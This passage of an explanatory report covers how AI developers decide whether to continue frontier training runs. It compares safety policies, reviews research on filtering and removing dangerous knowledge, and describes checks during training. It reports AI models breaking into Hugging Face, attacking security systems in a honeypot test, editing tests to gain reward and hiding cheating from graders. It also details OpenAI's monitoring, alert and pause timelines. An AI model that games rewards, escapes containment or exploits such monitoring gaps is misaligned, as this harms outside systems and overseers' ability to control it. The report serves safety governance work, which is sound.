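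Another problem with the old policy, according to Williams and Freund, was that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, since crossing one could lead to very costly safeguards or a pause. This is a serious objection to any if-then commitment in which the same company runs the test and bears the consequences. Removing those consequences makes it easier for the company to be honest, but it also makes the declaration less useful, because it commits the company to less.

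Their own first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps led regulators to intervene. Pausing would also have credibly signaled that the danger was serious. A report that admits high risk and then justifies continuing will not draw the same response. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

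Some critics complained more simply that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, replied in a personal post that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if others did not adopt similar commitments. He granted that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". The footnotes support what he said about revising the policy, but they don't excuse the company for leaving that impression uncorrected, which is Williams and Freund's criticism.

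Williams and Freund eventually came to a more favourable view. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last, because relying on the exception would have tempted a company to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They also value the Risk Reports, though these still depend heavily on Anthropic's own account of itself.

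But Anthropic had more choices than these three. Williams and Freund themselves suggest that it could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or a board vote before deploying models above a certain capability. It could also have promised a delay of limited length. In November 2026 it postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, although Amodei told the Associated Press that no specific incident or concern had prompted the decision. If the company could accept that delay voluntarily, it could probably have bound itself to one of similar length. The postponement is weak evidence, though, about whether Anthropic would have remained a leading developer after an open-ended pause.

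Williams and Freund argue that if the obstacle really is collective action, Anthropic ought to campaign harder for regulation. It has since done more of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation with risk assessments, outside testing, limits on the pace of development, and a rule against training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. That rule is close to the commitment Anthropic gave up, but it would bind competitors as well.

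### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, set separate thresholds for deploying a model and for training it further. It rated models low, medium, high or critical after taking safeguards into account. OpenAI would not release a model rated above medium or continue developing one rated critical. The blogger thezvi welcomed the separate thresholds in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*.

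The April 2025 version, still the basis for OpenAI's decisions about Astra, reduced the ratings to High and Critical. In its table of requirements, OpenAI specifies different safeguards depending on the area and the stage:

| Level and area | During development | Before large-scale internal use | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, biology and chemistry | Strong protection of the weights | Nothing further | Safeguards against misuse |
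| High, hacking | Strong protection of the weights | Safeguards against a misaligned model | Safeguards against misuse |
| High, AI research | Strong protection of the weights | Nothing further | Nothing further |
| Critical, any area | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for this level | Development safeguards apply | Development safeguards apply |

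A High result therefore doesn't stop training if OpenAI's security is good enough. A Critical result stops training until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Read literally, OpenAI could meet this condition by describing the safeguards in a document, but another part of the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk while development continues. Together, these provisions require OpenAI to write a standard for Critical models and then meet it. In 2025 it had not written this standard, and expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

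In August, before the update, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical in hacking and promised to slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Whether that was enough depends on how one reads the framework. It requires a halt for a model that has reached Critical, but only additional safeguards during development for one that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. A model that might already be Critical doesn't clearly fit either case. A precautionary reading would require a halt, while a narrow one would let OpenAI continue with extra safeguards until it had determined whether Astra was Critical.

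On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified the model as Critical and set out the safeguards that the company considered necessary at that level. Until then, outsiders could judge the ongoing training only against partial descriptions from August.

Some of the rules that OpenAI introduced in August are if-then commitments of a different kind. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the comparison is with an existing model, staff can apply the rule before deciding whether the new model has crossed a danger threshold. An if-then commitment has no effect if the developer wrongly believes that its condition hasn't been met. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that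 broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated the model's abilities, a failure that the new rule addresses.

OpenAI also promised to rewrite the framework itself, most of which dated from 2023, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* noted. It does not appear to have published a replacement by early December, but it has published parts of one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that a developer should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage: contained environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse for release.

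OpenAI's current framework lets it continue training unless a model crosses a threshold. Under the September proposal, it could continue only after making a written case for doing so, whatever the model's scores. This would help with models that hide their abilities or score low because of poor elicitation, since a low score would no longer be enough. But these are early guidelines, and OpenAI was still working on the framework that would turn them into rules.

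The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how OpenAI complies with new laws in California and the European Union. It adds little to the rules for training. Its risk process applies to models that OpenAI has released, and in some cases to internal models that might evade oversight. The Preparedness Framework remains the main source of rules for models still in training.

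### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind promised to act if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready. The company would either put further deployment or development on hold or take other steps, such as running more precise tests, to make sure that the model did not reach the dangerous level unprotected. It could therefore respond to a warning by running better tests and continue training. This makes sense if the original test was crude, but it also gives a developer an easy way to put off a pause.

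Later versions of the framework organised the response around alert thresholds. Under the September 2025 version, when a model reached an alert threshold, Google DeepMind would assess how close it was to the dangerous level and draw up a response plan. The plan could include changes to training, but the framework let the company decide what to put in it. The firmest requirement was that an internal body accept a safety case, a structured argument that the risk was acceptably low, before the company made a model at a dangerous level generally available. The same review applied to large-scale internal use of models that had reached the framework's dangerous levels for AI research.

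The framework recommends higher security levels for model weights as capability rises. Well before Anthropic rewrote its own policy, the company warned that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Under a similar clause in its framework, OpenAI can adjust its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards.

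The 2026 version adds earlier warning through the lower "tracked" capability levels. This is probably the most useful part of the framework for training decisions, because the company can learn that a successor may be dangerous while still planning it. The response plan covers whether the company then delays the successor.

### Can other developers' policies stop a training run?

In an early comparison of the first three policies, METR found that all of them included conditions for halting development as well as deployment. Other companies' policies are less consistent about this. The table shows the main policies as of 2025.

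| Developer | Can the policy stop training? | What sets off the strongest response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | The model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, and Meta can't reduce the risk enough |
| Microsoft | Yes, it promises to pause development and deployment | Microsoft finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce |
| Amazon | No explicit promise, since its commitment concerns deployment | The model crosses a critical threshold without adequate safeguards |
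| xAI | No explicit promise, since its limits concern models in use | The model answers too many dangerous requests or is too often dishonest in tests, or xAI learns of an imminent threat |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory (with Concordia AI) | Yes, by suspending development, deployment or both | The model crosses a "red line" for intolerable risk |

Meta's condition is hard to satisfy because of the word "uniquely". If a competitor's model could enable the same attack, Meta could argue that its own model did not meet the definition. Microsoft's promise is broader, but Microsoft itself judges when it has reduced a risk enough.

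The Shanghai laboratory, a research institute that trains its own models, wrote its framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. They intended it for other developers as well. The framework also sets "yellow lines", which are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards. China's commercial developers have been slower to publish such policies, and none was among the twelve companies with frontier safety policies at the end of 2025.

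### How outsiders scored the policies

Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the twelve companies' policies in December 2025 using 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries where failures can kill people, and grouped them into four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, reducing them, and governing the process. For each criterion, they compared each policy's text with what good practice would require.

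Total scores were low, ranging from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. So even the weakest company could improve a lot by borrowing from its competitors, but roughly half of what the researchers wanted was missing from every policy.

One of the most common omissions was a capability threshold for pausing development. Companies also generally failed to search systematically for dangers nobody had thought of. The missing pause thresholds matter most for training, because a general promise to stop if risks become unacceptable gives staff no specific result to watch for and lets the company always conclude that it hasn't reached the stopping point.

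The scores measure only what companies wrote, so a company could score badly despite having careful staff, or score well while ignoring its own policy. They also predate the 2026 revisions. Anthropic would probably now lose marks for dropping its promise to pause and gain some for its Risk Reports, but a single percentage would not show both changes. A developer deciding whether to continue a training run needs to know whether any evaluation result would require it to stop, and the researchers could not find a clear answer for most of the twelve companies.

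## Ways to train the model differently

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues proposed that a developer with an alarming result could adjust the training or build a weaker model instead of stopping or going ahead unchanged. Researchers have since tested several ways of doing so. Which one makes sense depends on the warning sign.

| Warning sign | Change to the training | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| High scores on dangerous biology | Filter the pretraining data, or confine the knowledge to weights that staff can delete | Some loss of nearby harmless knowledge |
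| A jump in hacking scores after RL | Give the model fewer hacking tasks | Probably weaker at defending software too |
| Cheating, deception or unauthorised access | Repair the rewards and start alignment training earlier | Staff time and slower RL |
| A forecast that puts the planned model near a threshold | Train a smaller model, or split the run into stages | A less capable model, or time spent testing |
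| An escape from a test environment, or poorly protected weights | Raise security before the run | Engineering work and delay |

As Shevlane and colleagues warned, changing how a model is trained can lower its test score without removing the ability being tested. Researchers can check for this by briefly training the changed model further on the dangerous material (fine-tuning) and measuring how quickly the ability returns. If it returns almost at once, the model probably never lost it.

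### Filtering the pretraining data

Filtering means removing text about a dangerous subject before pretraining, so that the model never learns from it. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists it among five safeguards in current use. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) noted that companies mentioning filtering did not give precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. Most of the useful public evidence therefore comes from research models.

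O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (another word for weights), on 550 billion tokens of text. Their filter had two steps:

1. A program searched every document for terms that a language model had picked out of papers on dangerous biology. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data.
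2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and rejected those it rated as dangerous.

The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training. A stricter filter skipped the classifier and rejected every document with two or more of the terms, which removed 8–9% of the data.

The researchers tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In another version of the test, the filtered models rated each answer separately and did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably harm their general knowledge or common-sense reasoning.

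The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. The attack took 17 hours on two chips, so the computing power needed would not deter anyone. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to get than computing power, because the collection of texts and tests they drew on cost more than $200,000 to create.

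Filtering had a smaller effect in Anthropic's experiment. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models of what they called a medium size, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering reduced the model's margin over chance by a third. Scores in chemistry, biology, prose and code did not drop significantly.

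But the unfiltered model already scored close to chance. The experiment shows that the filter moved the score in the right direction, but it provides little evidence about a model that knows the subject well. Chen and colleagues also left fine-tuning attacks for later work. A large classifier did best at sorting sample documents that the researchers had generated, but when they added it as a second check, the trained model's score on the dangerous questions rose slightly. A developer therefore can't tell how good a filter is without training a model on the filtered data.

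Filtering out individual words and phrases can remove a capability much more effectively than filtering out whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, too small to show real dangerous capabilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. When they filtered words and phrases, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent was about 1/30. The largest model trained without the filtered words and phrases scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and got slightly worse at biology.

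A model may not need to know much about a subject to learn to refuse questions about it. After refusal training, the model with medical words removed from its training data refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary questions. But the model with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

The strongest evidence against relying on filtering comes from models that work with proteins instead of language. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The models got worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at predicting others. Fine-tuning on proteins from the removed virus families then restored the lost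 performance, with only about $80 of computing time even for the largest model.

The difference in data may explain why O'Brien's models resisted attack and the protein models didn't. Attackers in both studies had access to cheap computing, but the protein attack used sequences from exactly the families that the filter had removed. A filter protects best against people who can't obtain the data it removed. For a company that keeps its weights private, this matters mainly if somebody steals them.

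### Confining or removing knowledge

A developer that discovers the danger after training a model is too late to filter the data, but it could try unlearning, which is further training meant to damage what the model knows about one subject. Unlearning costs much less than pretraining again, but further training tends to restore the knowledge quickly. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing their most thorough filter took 13 times as many tokens of fine-tuning as undoing a leading unlearning method. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) suggests that this is because unlearning can suppress an ability while leaving open the routes by which training would rebuild it. The paper proposes blocking those routes in advance.

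A more promising approach is to decide before training where the knowledge will go. The idea, which *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced, is to set aside a small part of the model for the dangerous subject. In the version that Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested in *Beyond Data Filtering*, training works like this:

1. When the model reads text labelled as dangerous, the training algorithm adjusts only the set-aside weights.
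2. When it reads text labelled as safe, those weights are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to manage without them.
3. When it reads unlabelled text, the whole model learns as usual.
4. After training, staff set the set-aside weights to zero.

Shilov and colleagues used this to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The model then needed 350 steps of fine-tuning on biology to catch up with an ordinary model, the same number as a model trained on strictly filtered data, while a model that had undergone unlearning needed only 50. The method took about 5–6% more computing power to reach the same general knowledge.

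Confinement's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. A filter strict enough to catch nearly all dangerous text also removes a lot of harmless text. Shilov and colleagues point out that O'Brien's classifier, when set to catch 98% of dangerous documents, was right about only 44% of those it flagged. A looser filter lets dangerous text through, and the model learns from it. With confinement, the set-aside weights already handle the dangerous subject, so they absorb most of what the model learns from unlabelled text about it. In one experiment, the researchers tried to remove Spanish from a small bilingual model and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the set-aside weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than 1 million tokens of it.

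*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its 800-million-parameter model had separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Staff can keep or delete each of the four modules, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. A vetted laboratory could have the virology module while everyone else goes without it. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject. When the researchers removed half the labels, deleting a module worked considerably better than filtering the training data.

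Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at sizes up to 5 billion parameters, and the larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on the deleted subject. They add that in absolute terms, however, the larger models were still better at the deleted subjects than the smaller ones. Capability thresholds are based on absolute ability. A developer could delete a module successfully and still find that its new model was more dangerous than the last one.

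The fine-tuning attack in this study was also mild, using about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than O'Brien's. The researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, and they don't know whether later training, such as RL, would blur the separation. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that Anthropic has not used the method in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

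Confinement has two drawbacks for training decisions. The developer has to choose the subjects before pretraining, so the method can't deal with a capability that first appears in a checkpoint. Also, until staff delete the modules, the company holds a complete copy of the dangerous model, which somebody could steal. Filtering avoids that risk because it never produces such a copy.

### When the dangerous skill is also the useful one

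These experiments mostly removed knowledge of a subject, which can be separated from other knowledge, though not cleanly. Hacking is harder to separate from programming. To find a flaw in a browser, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does and notice where it goes wrong, which is also how a programmer fixes bugs.

The cybersecurity module that Roland and colleagues built doesn't answer this objection. It held what the model had learned from about 40 million tokens of security research papers, while the rest of the model trained on ordinary code. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting the text of these papers, but nobody tested whether it also became worse at breaking into computer systems. The researchers accept that it may be impossible to separate skills cleanly where they overlap heavily.

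Filtering could still remove some of what makes a model useful to an attacker, such as descriptions of published flaws like the one Astra recalled during ExploitBench. But OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns flaws that nobody has found yet, which no filter can remove from the training data, so the objection is largely right for hacking.

The objection to filtering training data is even stronger for AI research, which draws on programming, mathematics and experimental design. A model without any of these skills would have little commercial value. A filter might remove only papers on training methods, but a model with those skills could probably reconstruct much of their content, and the company's own researchers would want the papers included.

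Even in biology, filtering training data works better against some dangers than others. It can remove facts about particular viruses, but several of OpenAI's tests for its High threshold measure the ability to work out why a laboratory procedure failed, which biologists also need for harmless everyday work.

A model can also look up information it didn't learn in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles how a model processes dangerous text, made them much worse at using the summaries, but no defence the researchers tried worked against fine-tuning and look-up together.

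How much this matters depends on what help the attacker needs. The researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who has the summary, and an attacker who can search for a paper can also read it, so a filtered model adds little. It would add more if it could search thousands of papers, find the few that matter and combine them, as AI agents increasingly do. A company can block or monitor such searches when the model runs on its own servers, but not when a thief runs a stolen copy elsewhere.

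Filtering training data is therefore most useful where the danger depends on specific facts that are hard to find. For dangerous skills that come from general ability, a developer has to address the risk through later training, the model's size or the security around it.

### Rewards and training tasks

A badly designed RL task can teach a model to cheat. Suppose the task is to repair a program, and an automatic grader runs tests on the result. If the model edits the tests so that they always pass, it gets the reward, and training makes it more likely to do it again.

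The developer can respond by repairing the task, for instance by keeping the tests where the model can't change them. This addresses the cause, because that trick no longer earns reward. But repairing tasks takes staff time, since a large RL run may use many of them and each may have its own loophole.

Alternatively, the developer can penalise cheating by training a reward model, a separate AI model that scores behaviour, to take points off when it detects a cheat. This covers tricks that nobody foresaw, but only if the reward model detects them. A model that cheats undetected still gets the full reward, so the training may teach it to hide its cheating instead of stopping. The number of detected cheats would fall in either case.

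To tell the difference, the developer needs a second detector, never used in training, and tasks that contain deliberate loopholes. If the reward model finds less cheating but the second detector finds as much as before, the model has learned to hide its cheating. OpenAI's honeypot test, in which Sol attacked the security systems around it and Astra did not, can serve as such a check if Astra hasn't trained on similar tasks.

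After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI changed the RL training of its most capable models. It is improving its reward models so that they detect and discourage unsafe behaviour across more tasks, and training models to be more honest about their actions and limitations. It is also adding training on behaviour that could cause harm when a model interacts with outside systems, and applying its main alignment techniques at more stages. These changes are well suited to the problem the break-in exposed, but OpenAI gave no figures on how much any of them helped.

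Alignment work could start even earlier, in the pretraining data. Chen and colleagues suggest removing papers that describe how an AI system might deceive people, sabotage work or game its rewards, along with documents that encourage it to do so. They haven't tested this, and it may not work. O'Brien and colleagues point to two studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to push into bad behaviour. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not for general tendencies, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

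If so, filtering probably won't make a model honest, because deception appears throughout fiction, history and the news. Filtering out technical details, such as how a particular company monitors its models, might work better. A model that had never read about the monitoring would find it harder to evade, whatever its tendencies.

For hacking, the developer can also cut the RL tasks that teach the skill. Hacking challenges are convenient for RL because an exploit either works or doesn't, so the developer may have included many of them to improve the model's coding. Dropping them is simple, but it may make the model worse at helping defenders find flaws. It also may not reduce the model's hacking ability much if the model learns the same skill from ordinary programming tasks.

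A small experiment would show whether leaving hacking tasks out of training makes a model less capable of hacking. Starting from the same checkpoint, the developer trains one copy of the model with the tasks and one without, then tests both on software flaws that neither has seen. The developer should also train the second copy on a few hacking tasks afterwards. If it quickly catches up, leaving the tasks out had only hidden the skill, and an attacker with the weights could bring it back just as easily.

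### A smaller model or a run in stages

A developer can train a smaller model without a theory of where a dangerous ability comes from. The major drawback is that this weakens everything else the model can do as well. The developer can use the forecast to choose the model's size. In the earlier example of an S-shaped curve, a model succeeded on 30% of tasks, and a successor with ten times the effective compute should reach 62%. To stay below 45% on the same curve, the developer could use only about three times the first model's effective compute.

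The limit has to apply to effective compute, not to the number of parameters. A model with fewer parameters can match a larger one if it trains on more data or with better algorithms. Extra RL or more time to work on each task can have the same effect, and both can be added after the developer has made its decision. The developer should therefore test the finished model with the highest token limits and best tools it has, and compare the score with the forecast. A score well above the forecast means that the limit has not kept the model's capabilities as low as intended.

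If the forecast is too uncertain to set a limit, the developer can split the run into stages and test the model between them. Suppose the developer still wants ten times its last model's effective compute, all from a larger run with the same algorithms, but will accept no more than threefold growth between tests. Two threefold stages would reach only nine times, so the run needs three stages, each multiplying effective compute by about 2.2. The developer would pause to test the model after using 22% of the planned computing power, and again after 46%.

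| Stop | Effective compute, relative to the last model | Share of the budget spent |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.2 times | 22% |
| Second | 4.6 times | 46% |
| End of run | 10 times | 100% |

A developer that abandons the run at the first stop therefore saves more than three quarters of the money. A developer that completes the run pays for the extra tests and some idle chips, and ends up with the same model it would have trained without the stops. Staging lets the developer find problems sooner but doesn't make the model safer, so it is only worth paying for if a bad result at a stop would change the plan.

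OpenAI used a version of this for RL in August. While its largest planned run was on hold, the company used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. Small runs are good for finding loopholes in rewards, because a loophole that earns reward in a small run will usually earn it in a large one. They are less reliable for ruling out behaviour that takes more skill than the small model has, because a model that can't yet break out of its test environment, for example, will pass a test of whether it does.

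### Security before the run

If a developer can't remove a dangerous skill and doesn't want a weaker model, it can still improve security. This makes it harder for people to steal the weights or misuse the skill, and harder for the model to reach systems it was never meant to access. Better security doesn't change the model's scores, so it can't create a false impression that the skill is gone.

OpenAI tightened its security while Astra was in development. It strengthened the protection and encryption of the model's weights, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused work on Astra that did not meet the new standard. It now runs model-written code in stronger isolation and has arranged its networks so that a single break-in should not give access to the internet or other internal systems.

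OpenAI reported that this caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and on 18 August many of the jobs it had paused were still waiting to move to the new environment. Some of the cost and delay came from the timing. A developer that notices warning signs in its previous model can do the same engineering before the new run starts, when the work holds up fewer people and chips.

The developer has to attack the new security to find out whether it works. OpenAI is building automated tests in which its own models continually run simulated attacks on these boundaries. These tests can miss weaknesses that a stronger attacker would find, and the model in training may become better at hacking than the models that tested its environment. The developer therefore has to repeat the attacks with new checkpoints during the run, in an environment so far tested only against weaker models.

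## Checks during a training run and the conditions for continuing

During a training run, staff can look for danger by testing checkpoints, which usually takes days, or by watching what the model does as it trains, which can take minutes. They depend on checkpoint tests during pretraining, because the model only reads and predicts text at that stage, but they need both methods during reinforcement learning.

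### Which checkpoints to test

METR found that the first three frontier safety policies typically called for evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. That requirement doesn't specify which checkpoints to test. According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI's 2023 draft framework called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled, while Anthropic's rule at the time was every fourfold increase.

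Shorter intervals between tests are better for catching abilities that appear suddenly. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* gives the example of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from examples in the prompt, which emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. At least two tests would fall within that increase if staff tested at every doubling of compute, but there might be only one if they tested at every fourfold increase. According to the post, the risk could change over a threefold increase or less, in which case an ability could emerge fully between two tests on the fourfold schedule.

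Tests also take time, and the model usually keeps training while staff run them. Suppose a run lasts 90 days at a steady pace and ends with ten times the effective compute of the developer's last model. Staff test the model each time effective compute doubles and again at the end. Each round takes ten days, within the one to two weeks that a METR evaluation needs.

| Checkpoint's effective compute, relative to the last model | Saved on | Results arrive on | Model in training by then |
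|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Day 18 | Day 28 | 3.1 times |
| 4 times | Day 36 | Day 46 | 5.1 times |
| 8 times | Day 72 | Day 82 | 9.1 times |
| 10 times | Day 90 | Day 100 | Run finished |

Until the run ends, evaluation results always come from a weaker model than the one in training. The difference is proportionally largest early in the run. Effective compute grows by more than half while staff wait for the first results, but by only 14% while they wait for the third.

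Anthropic's old sixfold buffer allowed for this delay. If the last model had just passed its test, the new one should have been safe up to six times that model's effective compute. After saving the fourfold checkpoint on day 36, staff would have had until the run reached sixfold on day 54 to get the results. But if the company had doubled its chips and finished the run in 45 days, they would have had only nine days, which is too short for a ten-day test.

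Some tests are too slow for any such schedule. An eight-week laboratory trial with novices that began on day 36 would end on day 92, after the training run. A sensible arrangement is to run quick automated tests on every scheduled checkpoint, call in specialists when a score jumps, and do the slowest trials on the previous model before the new run starts.

The developer could also pause training until each set of results arrives. If the 90-day run costs $450 million, a ten-day pause leaves $50 million of computing power idle, unless the developer has other work ready for the chips. If it keeps training and there is a 5% chance that it will abandon the run because of the results, it wastes $2.5 million on average. On cost alone, it should almost always continue. The reason to pause would have to be that ten more days of training could be dangerous, for example because somebody might steal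 the stronger weights. As a compromise, the developer could continue pretraining but block staff and tools from accessing the new checkpoints until the results arrive.

### Why an unfinished model may score low

A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining scores lower than the finished model will, partly because it has been trained on less data. Engineers also usually make the adjustments to a model's weights smaller towards the end of pretraining, which noticeably improves its predictions, and they often save some of the best data for last. The checkpoint also hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions or use tools, so it may be able to describe how an exploit works and still fail a hacking test because it doesn't run the commands.

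Testers can partly correct for this by training a copy of the checkpoint a little further. They lower the learning rate over a short final stretch of training, teach the copy to follow instructions and use tools, and then test it while the main run continues. OpenAI's 2023 draft also called for fine-tuning the test model on dangerous capabilities. These steps bring the score closer to what the finished model could do, but a few days of extra training can't reproduce the effects of a long reinforcement learning run.

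The previous model can help staff estimate the rest of the gap. Suppose its checkpoint at the same stage succeeded on 20% of hacking tasks, and the finished model on 50%. The odds of success rose fourfold, from 1:4 to 1:1. If the new checkpoint succeeds on 30%, applying the same factor gives an estimate of 63% for the finished model. The developer should compare that estimate with its alert threshold, rather than the raw 30%, which could look reassuring. The estimate will be too low if the new model will get much more RL than the previous one did.

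### When a model acts while it learns

Checks are more urgent during RL than when a model is only predicting text. During RL, the model runs code, uses tools and sometimes works for hours on one task, so it could harm an outside system before the run ends. A capability test can't prevent that harm if its results arrive ten days later.

Testing at each doubling of compute also works poorly during reinforcement learning (RL). If RL uses a fifth as much compute as pretraining did, it raises the total by only 20% and would never trigger a test, even though the model may gain much of its ability during this stage. Staff could instead test after a set number of training steps, or whenever the model starts earning rewards on tasks it used to fail.

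RL does provide one kind of evidence that pretraining lacks, because every attempt at a task leaves a record of what the model did. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier RL runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. Its rules of 18 August 2026 extended the coverage and set out what should happen after an alarm. As OpenAI describes it, the procedure works like this:

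1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. When they find something concerning, they pass it to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the model's use of tools, whatever reasoning is available and the full sequence of events, looking for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring has picked up the activity.
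4. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. If those teams can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The fifth step puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Staff who are still unsure after half an hour have to stop, which is the right default when a pause does little harm and a real break-in could do serious harm.

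However, these delays are long for an AI agent. The alert and the teams' investigation take half an hour each, counted only from when the monitoring detects something. A model working at several times human speed could do a good deal of damage in that hour.

OpenAI has since relied less on people to stop a run. Under its September guidelines, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This helps when the people on call are asleep, but someone can acknowledge an alert without resolving it. In November, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* that OpenAI trains models offline and stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research work, OpenAI can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

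Thirty-five seconds is fast enough for most purposes, so the main delay is now in deciding to give the order. An automatic stop avoids that delay, but only for violations that a program can recognise without much judgment, such as a model reaching the internet from a sealed environment. A model that appears to be deceiving its graders is harder to recognise, so people will probably have to look at the record.

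Frequent false alarms would make the procedure hard to sustain. Suppose an RL run produces a million sessions a day and the system wrongly pages the teams for one session in a million. That is one false alarm a day, and if the teams can dismiss 80% of them within half an hour, the run pauses needlessly about one and a half times a week. If the system is wrong for one session in 100,000, there are two needless pauses a day. Staff would then want to make the detectors less sensitive, which would let some real violations through.

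OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, though the figure varies widely between workloads. The percentage applies to inference, the computing that produces the model's output, so the increase for a whole training run is smaller. If inference takes up 60% of an RL run's computing power, monitoring adds 12% to the total. With the same number of chips, a 30-day run would last about three and a half days longer. That is a substantial delay, but it is shorter than OpenAI's pause in August, which stopped RL on its latest models intended for release for two weeks.

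Monitoring protects only against behaviour it can detect, and a capable model may sometimes hide what it is doing. A developer therefore needs reasons to expect that a run will be safe, rather than waiting for monitoring to detect a problem.

### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a report that sets out those reasons. According to *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, a paper published by GovAI, its argument applies to a particular setting. A safety case for releasing a model would therefore not by itself justify training it further. The person writing a safety case starts with one main claim, divides it into smaller claims that would together make it true, and gives evidence for each.

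Suppose a developer wants to continue an RL run for another four weeks. The main claim is that doing so is acceptably safe. Part of the safety case might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't reach outside systems from its training environment | Specialists and other AI models attacked the environment and failed to get out | A new flaw in the software that confines the model |
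| If the model tries, staff will stop it before it does serious harm | Staff staged violations and timed how long each took to stop | Alerts that nobody answers in time |
| Training isn't making the model more inclined to try | Successive checkpoints left deliberate loopholes alone | Signs that the model recognises the tests |
| Thieves can't easily steal the weights | Security staff tried to copy them | A change in who has access |

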